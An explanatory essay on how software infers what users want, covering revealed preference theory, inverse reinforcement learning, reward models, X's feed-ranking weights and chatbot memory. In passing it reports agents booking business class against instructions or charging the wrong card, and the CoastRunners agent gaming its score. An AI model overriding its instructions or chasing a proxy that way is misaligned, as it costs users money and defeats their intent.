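# Inferring what users want from what they do: methods, limits, risks and safeguards

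## What does it mean for a machine to infer what a person wants?

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from evidence such as their clicks, purchases, ratings, conversations and written instructions. Economists developed much of the theory in the twentieth century, using shoppers' purchases as data. Software now infers preferences on a far larger scale, in social media feeds, shopping sites, chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel with little supervision). These programs cannot observe directly what a person wants, so they act on an estimate, and the consequences depend a good deal on exactly what they are estimating.

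Suppose a traveller types "Buy me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday" into a booking agent. A direct flight costs €115, but the agent pays €92 for a non-refundable ticket on a flight that leaves on Friday evening, stops in Frankfurt for fourteen hours and lands on Saturday afternoon.

The agent carried out the instruction but did not serve the traveller's intent, meaning what he wanted the request to achieve. He wanted to reach Lisbon in time for his sister's birthday lunch without spending much. He also has wider preferences, which he never thought to mention because they hold on every trip. He would rather pay €23 than spend a night in an airport, and he likes a ticket he can cancel. Finally, he has interests, meaning what is good for him regardless of what he wants. He is recovering from a back operation, so a night on a bench will harm him even if he doesn't mind the idea when he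 books.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, treats these as rival answers to what an AI system should follow, and adds moral values to the list. He reports that technical researchers broadly agree nobody wants an agent that takes instructions extremely literally, but he doubts that following intent is enough. A person can form an intention by mistake, and an agent that works faster than its user can supervise will face choices the user never formed an intention about. Here he draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that intentions belong to partial plans that people fill in as they go. The traveller had such a plan. He had chosen a city and a day and wanted to save money, but the agent bought the ticket before he had filled in the rest.

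Disobeying instructions is a different fault from misjudging what a person wants, and we can recognize it without a theory of preference. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an evaluation of AI agents, reports that some agents booked business class against instructions and that one charged the wrong credit card and could not reverse the payment.

The Lisbon ticket is harder to judge, and a test with simulated users shows why. In one task from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a benchmark for chat assistants, a traveller wants to fly from New York to Los Angeles and asks for the cheapest option that satisfies her preferences, without saying what they are. The assistant immediately recorded the cheapest plausible flight. She objected only afterwards that it was not on American Airlines and had no lounge access, and the choice earned no credit. *PersonaChatBench* still counts the assistant's reading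 of the request as defensible, but the cheapest plausible flight was the best one on only three of the 19 tasks. Taking a request at face value is therefore also a guess about what the person wants, and in this small sample the guess was usually wrong.

Even with a complete ranking of the user's preferred destinations, airlines and layovers, an assistant could not have known whether to buy a refundable ticket. That also depends on how the user feels about the risk of plans changing, and people differ in their attitudes to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two imaginary diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a dinner at restaurant A more than twice as much as one at restaurant B. Both think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at A, and both are certain of getting one at B. Nate tries A and Kate goes to B. An assistant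 that chose by multiplying value by probability would send both of them to A, even though Kate prefers the certain table at B.

### Stated, revealed and considered preferences

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that what people rank can be ambiguous. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter, so a record of the goods alone can mislead.

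A stated preference is what a person says they want in an instruction, a survey or a rating, as when a diner asks for no onions. A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want. A shopper who buys a more expensive coffee every week instead of the supermarket's own brand reveals a preference for it, though she may never have put it into words. A considered preference is what a person would choose with good information, time to reflect and self-control. For example, a tenant who rented a flat above a bar would have chosen the one across the road if she had visited at night. *Preferences*, part of the online textbook AI Safety Book, defines a stricter version called the idealized preference, which assumes perfect information and judgement.

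People's choices can differ greatly from their considered preferences. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used...*, a paper on how online platforms direct attention. Some people lament how heated online argument has become but keep engaging with posts that provoke outrage. In the moment, they may underestimate the cumulative harm, see no better alternative, or give in to impulse.

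What a person asks for, what they usually choose and what they would choose after reflection can all differ. The traveller bound for Lisbon asked for the cheapest flight, but on each of his last ten bookings he paid extra to fly with the airline whose points he collects. If he spent half an hour working out what the points are worth, and remembered that his father is waiting for a hospital date, he would buy a refundable direct ticket from another airline. His message is good evidence for the cheapest ticket and his booking history is good evidence for his usual airline, but nothing he has said or done supports the refundable ticket. A designer has to correct the evidence to reach that answer, and Gabriel notes that the method is then no longer strictly empirical. It is also contested whether the considered preference should take priority over the other two.

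### What the software works with

A program generally represents its guess about what a person wants as a reward function, a rule that gives each action or outcome a number for how much the person wants it. The program then looks for whatever gets the highest number and ignores anything the rule leaves out. Gabriel describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to maximise its score by circling to collect points, and never finished the race.

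A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for a user, such as posts in a social media feed. Lazar and colleagues describe the usual sequence on large platforms. Simple rules select a set of candidates, a more complex model scores each one, and a final pass adjusts the order, e.g. to separate near-identical items. The score is usually a weighted sum of predicted engagement, predicted answers to user surveys, and the output of programs that check posts against platform policy. Engagement means measured use, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Behavioural data dominate the score, so a feed mostly reflects the revealed preferences that a phone or browser can record.

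Chatbots depend more on judgements that people state outright. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. The AI Safety Book treats these rankings as stated preferences, and notes that they fail once a task becomes too complex for people to judge. The people who compare answers also may not be the people who later use the chatbot, and they judge how an answer reads, often before anyone has acted on it.

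### From Samuelson's shoppers to software

Nineteenth-century economists explained demand by the pleasure that goods give. In *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands recounts how their successors in the 1930s dropped quantities of pleasure and kept only a ranking of better and worse. The American economist Paul Samuelson wanted to go further. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), he complained that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He argued, in effect, that if economists could not know pleasure by introspection, they had no reason to trust introspection about rankings. He wanted a theory of demand based on choices, which anybody can observe.

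Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) state in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that if a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the basket she bought. Samuelson added a test of consistency, the weak axiom of revealed preference, which makes no reference to her state of mind. If she has chosen a coffee basket over an affordable tea basket, she must not choose the tea on another day when she could have afforded the coffee.

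In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the test to whole chains of choices. A shopper fails it by preferring tea to coffee, cocoa to tea, and coffee to cocoa. In 1967 Sydney Afriat considered the more realistic case of a limited record of purchases. He showed that if the record passes a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's test, one can construct a utility function, a numerical score for every basket, under which each purchase was the best the shopper could afford. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, observes that a programme meant to rid economics of utility ended up supplying tools for deriving it from choices. Economists now use those tools to predict choices they have not seen from those they have.

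A machine that serves people needs to take the same step. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which they defined, as quoted by Gabriel, as extracting a reward function from observed behaviour, given that the behaviour is optimal. This resembles inferring what a shopper wants from a shopping basket, but the observed behaviour might instead be a driver's route or what a viewer watches in an evening.

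However, the purpose has changed. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson compared how economists and physicists use maximisation. He argued that in both fields, a maximum principle often describes observations more compactly. For example, light takes the quickest path between two points, but this doesn't mean it intends to. On this reading, a utility function summarises what a shopper does without implying that it is good for her. A booking agent or a feed, by contrast, uses the same kind of function to decide what to do for her next.

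A mistaken inference has different consequences when a machine acts on it. Beck discusses Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. An observer who misjudges what Sam believed would conclude that she likes wasabi. An economist who makes that error will issue a bad forecast, which Sam's next meal will expose, but a kitchen robot will serve her more wasabi. Once a machine does the choosing, the record of choices also stops being an independent check on its inferences. The traveller's eleventh booking reflects the agent's estimate of his taste at least as much as the taste itself, and unless he complains, it may be recorded as another revealed preference.

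Predicting a person's choices requires only accuracy, but acting for that person also requires a reason to give weight to the pattern in those choices. Gabriel finds it unclear why revealed preferences should have this authority, given that people choose badly out of ignorance, addiction or impatience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few people think well-being consists in satisfying just any preference. Economists were drawing conclusions about welfare from choices long before a program could act on them, so it would be unfair to blame engineers alone for this step. According to Econlib, an economics website, Samuelson's goal was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off.

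### Why systems guess at all

Even an agent that only follows orders, which a cautious designer might prefer, has to infer what a person wants, because orders are incomplete. Someone who asks for a flight does not list their preferences about luggage, layovers, the other airport across town and the right to cancel.

Asking questions fills the gaps but takes up the user's attention. *UserBench* (2025), which tests how well assistants draw out unspoken preferences, includes a sample dialogue about a flight from Los Angeles to New York. The assistant asks several questions about airlines and amenities in one message, and the simulated traveller rejects them as too vague. A narrower question, about paying more for a shorter journey, reveals that long layovers make this traveller restless. The assistant gives its answer on the ninth turn. Nine turns may be reasonable for a business trip, but few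 people would put up with them to order a taxi, and nobody could do so for each post in a feed.

Asking people what they want does not always work either. Some struggle to put it into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) excluded six participants whose written instructions to an AI agent conveyed nothing about their preferences. Others have no settled preference to report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes rankings that a person could complete with a little reflection, rankings that they could complete in several ways, and options that they cannot compare at all. A good question helps a traveller who has never thought about layovers, but when someone has no preference yet, the question may well shape the answer. People also volunteer little about what they want. Lazar and colleagues note that only a small minority of users adopt the controls that feeds offer.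 The remaining evidence is behaviour, which users supply without any effort.

### What it means to amplify a preference

Waiters and travel clerks also guess what people want. The worry about machines is what happens after the guess. Amplifying a preference here means acting on a guess about it repeatedly, at scale, and with more power than the person had. If the guess is wrong, the error grows too.

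The agent might conclude from one booking, made late on a tired evening, that the traveller likes 6 a.m. departures. A clerk who drew the same conclusion would book one bad flight before the traveller complained. The agent can apply it to every trip he takes, and if the conclusion comes from a general rule in the software, other users get early flights too. More data would correct for random errors in the record, but not for an error that always runs in the same direction, such as a rule that counts every late-night click as a wish for more of the same. The extra data may only make the system more confident. On the largest platforms, such a rule can affect a huge number of people, since a small set of firms, according to Lazar and colleagues, control the attention of billions.

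A more powerful system can do more harm by pursuing a slightly wrong goal. Gabriel warns that a system usually pursues a proxy, or stand-in, for the real goal, and that even when the proxy is almost right, the outcome that scores highest on it could be disastrous by the person's true objective. Price is a decent proxy for what the traveller wanted from a fare. Someone who searches for ten minutes on a phone and picks the lowest price will probably end up with a tolerable flight. An agent able to compare every fare and connection finds the ticket with fourteen hours in Frankfurt, because it saves another €23. Today, people can often reject such results before they do any harm. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a chatbot affects the world largely through the people who read its answers, while an agent acts directly. A chatbot could have suggested the Frankfurt ticket without doing any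 damage, since the traveller would have looked at the arrival time before he paid.

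## How is a goal worked out from actions and words?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and the program searches for a policy, which specifies what an agent does in each situation, that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour, which is useful when the reward is hard to write down. *Learning from humans* (2018), an introductory article in The Gradient, gives the example of driving. A programmer would have to list everything that matters on the road and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, whereas records of human driving already reflect those judgements.

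The calculation starts with the states the person can be in, the actions open to them in each state, and where each action is likely to lead. Researchers usually write this as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. In a flight search, the state might be the page of results, and the actions might be choosing each of the flights on it. The program also needs a record of what the person did and a set of candidate reward functions, such as one in which price matters most and one in which time matters most.

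To connect wants to actions, the program needs an assumption about how people choose. It can then calculate how probable the recorded actions and words would be under each candidate goal, and give more weight to the goals that make them more probable.

### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), made the strongest possible assumption, that the person behaves optimally. The Gradient sets out the condition that a reward function must then meet. Call the action that the person takes in each state a₁. For every other action a, in every state,

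(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P₁ and Pₐ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the two actions, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total reward the person can expect from each state by carrying on as before. The condition requires that taking another action for one step never increases this total.

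A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because every action is then equally good. Doubling every reward also preserves the inequality, as does adding the same amount to every state. These changes are fairly harmless, but other solutions imply different goals. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), give the example of an agent that keeps choosing the same action. The action returns it to the same state 40% of the time and leads to each of two other states 30% of the time. The agent may value any one of the three states.

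Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among the solutions. According to The Gradient, one is to prefer the reward function that makes the observed action better than the next best by the widest margin, and the other is to prefer small rewards that are zero in most states. Both are sensible ways to get a usable answer, but neither is evidence about the person. The second rule favours explanations with a few specific goals, which probably suits a delivery robot better than a person deciding how to spend a day off.

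Watching for longer in the same setting does not remove the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that it remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. The paper looks instead to more varied evidence, such as behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments. A traveller who keeps avoiding layovers in Frankfurt may value time or may dislike Frankfurt airport, and seeing whether they also avoid layovers in Zurich would help to tell which.

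### Allowing for mistakes

If a program assumes that people choose perfectly, one accidental click on the slower flight rules out the possibility that time matters most. Most later methods therefore assume noisy rationality: people choose better options more often, with random errors. The usual formula makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × its value). Written out in full,

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

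The number β (beta) measures how reliably we assume a person chooses the best option. At β = 0, she is equally likely to choose any option, whatever she wants. When β is large, she almost always chooses the best one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula from a person who settles for good enough. The formula gives the distribution that results if we fix how far her choices fall short of the best on average and assume nothing else about them. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

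Suppose a user picks a €180 direct flight over a €120 flight with a layover that takes two hours longer. If price matters most to the user, each €100 lowers a flight's value by one point, so the direct flight is worth −1.8 and the layover flight −1.2. If time matters most, each hour saved adds one point, so the direct flight is worth 2 and the layover flight 0. The program starts by treating these two possibilities as equally likely and assumes that β = 1.

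A user who cares mostly about price would pick the direct flight with probability exp(−1.8) / (exp(−1.8) + exp(−1.2)), or about 0.354. For a user who cares mostly about time, the probability is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), or about 0.881. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the observed choice under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to one. The probability that time matters most is now 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.354), or about 0.71. If the user makes the same choice on the next trip, the program repeats the step from 0.71 and reaches about 0.86.

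| Assumed β | Probability that time matters most, after one choice | After two identical choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The user did the same thing in every row. One choice shifts the program's belief slightly more when it assumes the person is reliable (β = 3) than two choices do when it assumes the person is less reliable (β = 1). The formula contains β and the values only as a product, so tripling β has the same effect as tripling every value. The program therefore cannot distinguish a careful person with mild feelings about layovers from a careless person with strong ones by their choices. Behaviour alone cannot reveal the planner, the process by which a person turns wants into actions, so the designer has to make an assumption about it.

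### Bayesian and maximum-entropy versions

Ramachandran and Amir applied the flight calculation to whole reward functions. Their program starts with a prior, which gives every reward function a probability before any behaviour is observed. It treats each observed action as more likely the higher its long-run value, which includes the rewards that follow if the person acts well afterwards. A parameter with the same role as β sets how much confidence to place in the person's ability to choose. The output is a probability distribution over reward functions, so it shows how uncertain the inference is.

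Ramachandran and Amir suggest a flat prior when the designer knows nothing, and one concentrated near zero when most states probably don't matter. They also prove that when the person's policy is optimal and fully known, the Ng and Russell method gives the single most probable reward function under one prior of the second kind. The earlier rules of thumb were therefore, in effect, a prior belief about what people want. In simulations with two kinds of imperfect agent, the Bayesian program came substantially closer to the true rewards than the older method. However, the simulations drew those rewards from a known distribution, and the distribution of a real traveller's wants is unknown.

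A program can act while it is still unsure of the user's goal. Ramachandran and Amir show that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is best for the probability-weighted average of the candidate reward functions. In the flight example, a time-minded user loses 2 points if the agent wrongly books a layover, while a price-minded user loses only 0.6 if it wrongly books a direct flight. The agent should therefore book the direct flight whenever the probability that time matters most exceeds about 0.23, which means it would have done so at even odds, before seeing any choices. This result depends heavily on putting the two candidates' points on a common scale, which the observed choices do not supply.

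Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived a similar formula in a different way. They describe each path by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. They then look for a probability distribution over paths that reproduces the average features of the observed trips. Many distributions do this, so they choose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond matching those averages. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

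The formula gives different predictions depending on whether it is applied to whole routes or to each turning. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first road. If drivers choose at each turning, half should take the third route and a quarter should take each of the others. If they choose among whole routes, a third should take each. A program that assumed drivers chose at each turning, but saw them split evenly among the routes, would infer that the third route was worse than the others.

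Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs recorded more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. The program learned one set of weights for 22 features of roads and turns, then predicted the routes of 7,403 further trips from their start and destination. Its predictions overlapped with the real routes for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a model that chose the fastest route. The overlap was at least 90% on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model. Learning the drivers' preferences therefore predicted their routes modestly better than assuming they took the fastest one. The weights describe the drivers as a group, so one driver's dislike of motorways would have had little effect on them.

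### Choosing between two answers

Comparisons are the simplest case, because the person has only two options. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons that now underlies much of the training of chatbots. If r is the score of an option,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the noisy-rationality formula with two options and β = 1. Jeon and colleagues keep β in the formula and treat it as the most obvious instance of their general scheme. They apply it to two robot movements, but it works equally well for two answers to a question about back pain. If a reward model scores the answers 2 and 0, the formula gives a predicted probability of 0.88 that a rater will pick the first, the same as for the time-minded traveller.

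In training, the developer uses the formula in reverse, adjusting the reward model until the raters' actual judgements become as probable as possible. If a rater picks the answer with the lower score, the adjustment narrows the gap or reverses it. Jeon and colleagues credit Christiano and others with introducing deep neural networks as the reward function in 2017. These networks can score behaviour that nobody has compared.

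Only the gap between two scores affects the prediction. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing, so a high score does not mean that an answer is good in any absolute sense. The formula also treats disagreement as noise. If 70 of 100 raters prefer a short answer to a detailed one, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85. The gap is the same whether all the raters were unsure or 70 firmly wanted brevity and 30 firmly wanted detail. A chatbot trained to raise that score will tend to give everyone the short answer.

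### How people read one another

People make similar inferences about each other all the time. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. They propose that an observer imagines how a roughly rational person would plan for each possible goal, and then works backwards:

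P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The surroundings matter because they determine which actions are efficient. A detour around a wall is weak evidence of where someone is going if the wall had no opening.

To test the idea, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. The viewers were told that the dots were intelligent aliens. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. They divided their ratings between A and B while the path was still a good route to both. They became confident once the dot had passed the obstacle and stepped towards one of them. The model that matched their ratings best allowed the dot to change its goal along the way. A model with one fixed goal can explain a change of direction only by lowering β, which means treating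 the dot as erratic.

The flight calculation has the same weakness. The figure of 0.86 after two choices depends on the user wanting the same thing on both trips. If there is a one-in-four chance that the user's priority was redrawn at even odds between the trips, the figure falls to about 0.83. The correction is small for two trips, but over several years of bookings it determines whether choices from a student's first summer still count once she has a salary.

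The maze experiment is good evidence that people's judgements follow this pattern when the possible goals are few and visible. It is weaker evidence for how people judge the goal of the woman in the street, whose errand might be anything.

### Corrections, silence and requests

People reveal what they want through more than clicks and movements. Jeon and colleagues argue that demonstrations, corrections, instructions and even doing nothing are all choices, and that the same formula can handle them. The designer has to specify the options the person was choosing from and what each option would have meant for the machine's behaviour. Jeon and colleagues call this second part the grounding.

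A person who switches off a robot could instead have let it complete its planned movement. The robot should infer that she probably prefers it to stay where it is, and avoid similar movements in future. By the same reasoning, if she watches and does nothing, her silence is mild evidence that the plan is acceptable. But if she was in another room, she never faced the choice, so her silence is not evidence of approval. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that a designer may get an implicit set of options wrong, because nobody observes it directly.

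The state of a room can also be evidence of what people want. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its goal over a paved path or a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too. Jeon and colleagues also interpret praise and punishment relative to what the person expected, since studies found that people reward a robot for doing better than they thought it would. A robot that treated every punishment as an absolute score would misread a teacher with high expectations.

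A request is also an action that a person chooses with a goal in mind. Jeon and colleagues consider the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot could obey it by never moving, but a speaker who wanted that would more likely have told the robot to stand still. Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic reasoning, and it follows from the formula once the program takes into account what else the person could have said.

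Suppose the robot can stay dry in four ways, by standing still or by taking one of three routes along the bank, and the program treats all four as equally acceptable to the speaker. She chooses between two sentences, "Do not go into the water" and "Stand still". If she wants the robot to stand still, the first sentence works one time in four and the second always works. If she wants it to travel along the bank, the first works three times in four and the second never does. Let success be worth one point and set β = 3. She would then say "Do not go into the water" with probability 0.10 if she wants the robot to stand still and 0.90 if she wants it to travel. If the program starts with even odds on the two goals, hearing that sentence leads it to assign a 90% probability to travel.

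This also explains how an assistant can misread a short request. Someone who asks for "the cheapest flight" could have written "the cheapest direct flight". A program that counts both sentences among her options will infer from the missing word that she doesn't mind a layover, though she may have left it out just to save typing. The basic formula has no term for the effort of saying more, so a program that uses it infers too much from what people leave out.

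Because each piece of evidence takes the same form, a program can combine a request, a correction and a past choice by multiplying their probabilities. This is valid only if the pieces are independent once we know what the person wants. For example, a user who accepts the agent's first suggestion three times out of habit has not given three independent endorsements. Jeon and colleagues found in their simulations that the program learned most from demonstrations at the start, and that comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

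### Where the candidate goals come from

All of these calculations select from the goals or reward functions that the designer included. If the flight program includes only price and time, it cannot infer that the user is avoiding an airport where she once lost a suitcase. Language models can widen the list by proposing goals in ordinary words.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a method called GOOD (Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog). It keeps a list of candidate goals in plain language, each with a probability. At each turn of the conversation, a language model simulates a user with each candidate goal to estimate how likely that user would be to say what the real user said. The program then updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule, drops goals that have become implausible and adds new ones. For example, if a customer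 asks a kitchen robot for something light and then turns down a salad, the program can add a goal that its designer never thought of.

In GOOD, the language model's role-play replaces the explicit formula for how people choose. That probably makes the simulated user more lifelike, since the model's training data contains far more of how people talk than any formula does. But it also makes the assumption about how people choose harder to inspect. A designer can change β in the formula from 3 to 1 and see how the result changes, but has no similar parameter to adjust if the language model simulates people as blunter than they are.

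Language models can also judge the candidates directly from actions, with mixed results. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples from a puzzle in which an agent stacks lettered blocks and a model has to identify the arrangement it is building. After a sequence of moves that clearly stacked A, S and C, the model picked the right goal. In another case, after a single move that fitted many arrangements, it reasonably rated them all equally likely. But after a first move involving block P, it favoured goals in which P was prominent, and the true goal was not one of them.

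## What do today's products read, and how well do they guess?

Commercial recommender systems mostly predict what a user will do next, such as whether they will click on an item, watch it to the end or hide it. This is easier than inferring the goal behind a person's actions, which is what inverse reinforcement learning tries to do. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual set-up as a scoring function s(u, i, c), which estimates how useful it would be to recommend item i to user u in context c. The context may include the time of day and the user's location, device and recent activity. The system learns this function from the logged behaviour of many users, then shows each user the highest-scoring items.

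### What a feed records

Platforms log explicit signals, which users give in order to express a view, such as liking a post or pressing "not interested". They also log implicit signals, such as purchases, searches and the time a post spends on the screen. Lazar and colleagues add mouse-overs and pauses in scrolling, and argue that recommendations get much worse without this constant logging. Implicit signals are far more common. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, a test of how well AI models understand individual users, put the explicit share of social-media signals at about 5%.

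Implicit signals are also harder to interpret. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that a user who never clicked on an item may never have seen it, so the missing click doesn't show a lack of interest. A click may also partly reflect an item's position, because people pay more attention to the top of a list.

Netflix moved from explicit to implicit evidence as its service grew. In the Netflix Prize era, which De Pasquale and colleagues date from 2006 to 2010, researchers competed to predict how many stars a user would give a film. Many of the winning entries gave each user and each film a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100, then multiplied the matching numbers and added the results to get a predicted score. If one number happened to track how romantic a film was, a viewer with a high number in that place would get a high predicted score for *Titanic*. Netflix later relied more on what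 people watched, and in 2017 it replaced the stars with a thumbs up or down.

Other companies made the same move. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues report in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) that developers had widely abandoned systems that used ratings because those systems were worse at predicting behaviour. Judging systems by how well they predict behaviour favours behavioural data from the start. A five-star rating for a documentary may accurately describe a viewer's taste but poorly predict what she watches after work.

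### How X turns predictions into a ranking

In August 2026 the social network X, formerly Twitter, published the weights its feed uses to score posts. A model called Phoenix estimates the probability that a particular viewer will like a post, reply to it, report it and so on. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the code, counts about sixty such predictions for each post. The system multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds up the results to get the post's final score.

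Antipov (2026) lists the main weights in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"). A like counts for 0.5, a repost for 1, following the author for 4, a reply for 5 and copying the link for 20. Negative reactions have much larger weights: −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting and −234 for a report.

The table applies five of these weights to two posts, using invented probabilities for one viewer. Post A is a museum's photograph and post B is an argument about politics.

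| Predicted action | Weight | Probability for A | Adds to A | Probability for B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.02% | −0.009 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.005% | −0.012 |
| Total | | | 0.109 | | 0.205 |

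The viewer is more than twice as likely to like the photograph, but the argument ranks first because she is more likely to reply to it.

The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that the viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has received. After the release, some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov explains that X's developers added a note the next day to correct this. On average, the predicted probability of a report is over a thousand times lower than that of a like, so it would barely affect the ranking without a large weight.

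*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) separates the forecast of how a user will react from the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth in this calculation. In the August weights, a reply is worth 5, down from 13.5. With the old reply weight and everything else in the table unchanged, the argument's lead over the photograph would be more than three times as large.

Changing a weight can reverse the order even when the predictions about the viewer stay the same. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the reply weight rises to 20 for an original post if the viewer and the author follow each other. If a friend rather than a museum had posted the photograph, it would have scored 0.259 and ranked first.

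The formula also rewards attention that people may not mean to give. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argued that predicting whether people will pause on a post favours trashy content that they can't help looking at, and welcomed the apparent absence of such signals from the 2023 formula. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the 2026 code adds 0.004 points for every second that the model predicts the viewer will spend on a post. On the raw weights, a predicted 25 seconds counts as much as a predicted 20% chance of a like.

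Outsiders still can't inspect the whole system. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced X's 2025 release backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 points where the code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The August release filled some of these gaps, but Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. Even the complete code would not show how often the predictions are right, or whether viewers are glad to have seen the posts.

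### What chatbots remember

A chatbot has access to less behaviour than a feed, but its users reveal a good deal in passing. Jiang and colleagues assume that most people treat a general-purpose assistant as a tool, so they seldom state their preferences but reveal them through what they ask it to write, translate or explain. For example, a man who mentions his wheelchair when asking for an email to his landlord about a broken lift has given the assistant information that is relevant to any restaurant it later suggests.

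ChatGPT can save details about a user as memories, short notes that it uses in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined the records of 80 people who had each held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and used it actively for at least 90 days. The records contained memories for 65 of them, drawn from 1,058 conversations. Users had asked for only 84 of these memories, or 4.1%. ChatGPT had saved the others, nearly 2,000, without being asked, because the details seemed useful for future conversations.

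The exact share depends on how researchers recognise a request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which looks at health information in ChatGPT logs, checks the user's message just before each memory for wording at least 80% similar to an explicit command. If there is no match, it classifies the memory as automatic. The 80% threshold allows for typing errors but will probably miss some unusually worded requests.

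The system still has to turn individual notes into a profile that the model can use. Jiang and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In one, a language model reads the user's activity in chronological batches, adding, editing, merging and removing entries in a written summary as it goes. The other, a commercial product called Mem0, stores short dated facts and retrieves the few closest in meaning to the current question.

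With either kind of memory, a model processes about 3,000 to 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per request, compared with over 400,000 when it works from the full history. But both methods lose detail. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the written summary ended up with 66 lines and kept about 83% of the facts that had entered it. Each update dropped or reworded about 14% of the lines. The written summary has the practical advantage that the user can read it and correct mistakes.

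### From scrolling to a preference

Jiang and colleagues also had to decide how much behaviour it takes to establish a preference. They started with more than a million social-media events from 200 test users over 30 days. In nearly 64% of the events, the user skipped the post. A skip may mean dislike, but the user may also have been busy or distracted, so their method treats skipping as evidence of dislike only when the user skips many similar posts in a short time.

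For clearer signals, such as likes, dislikes and lingering views, the method generates up to three preferences that might explain each event, each with a confidence score. Someone who saves a video about baking bread in a tiny kitchen might like baking, small flats or the presenter. The method keeps positive preferences that score at least 0.75 and negative ones that score at least 0.55.

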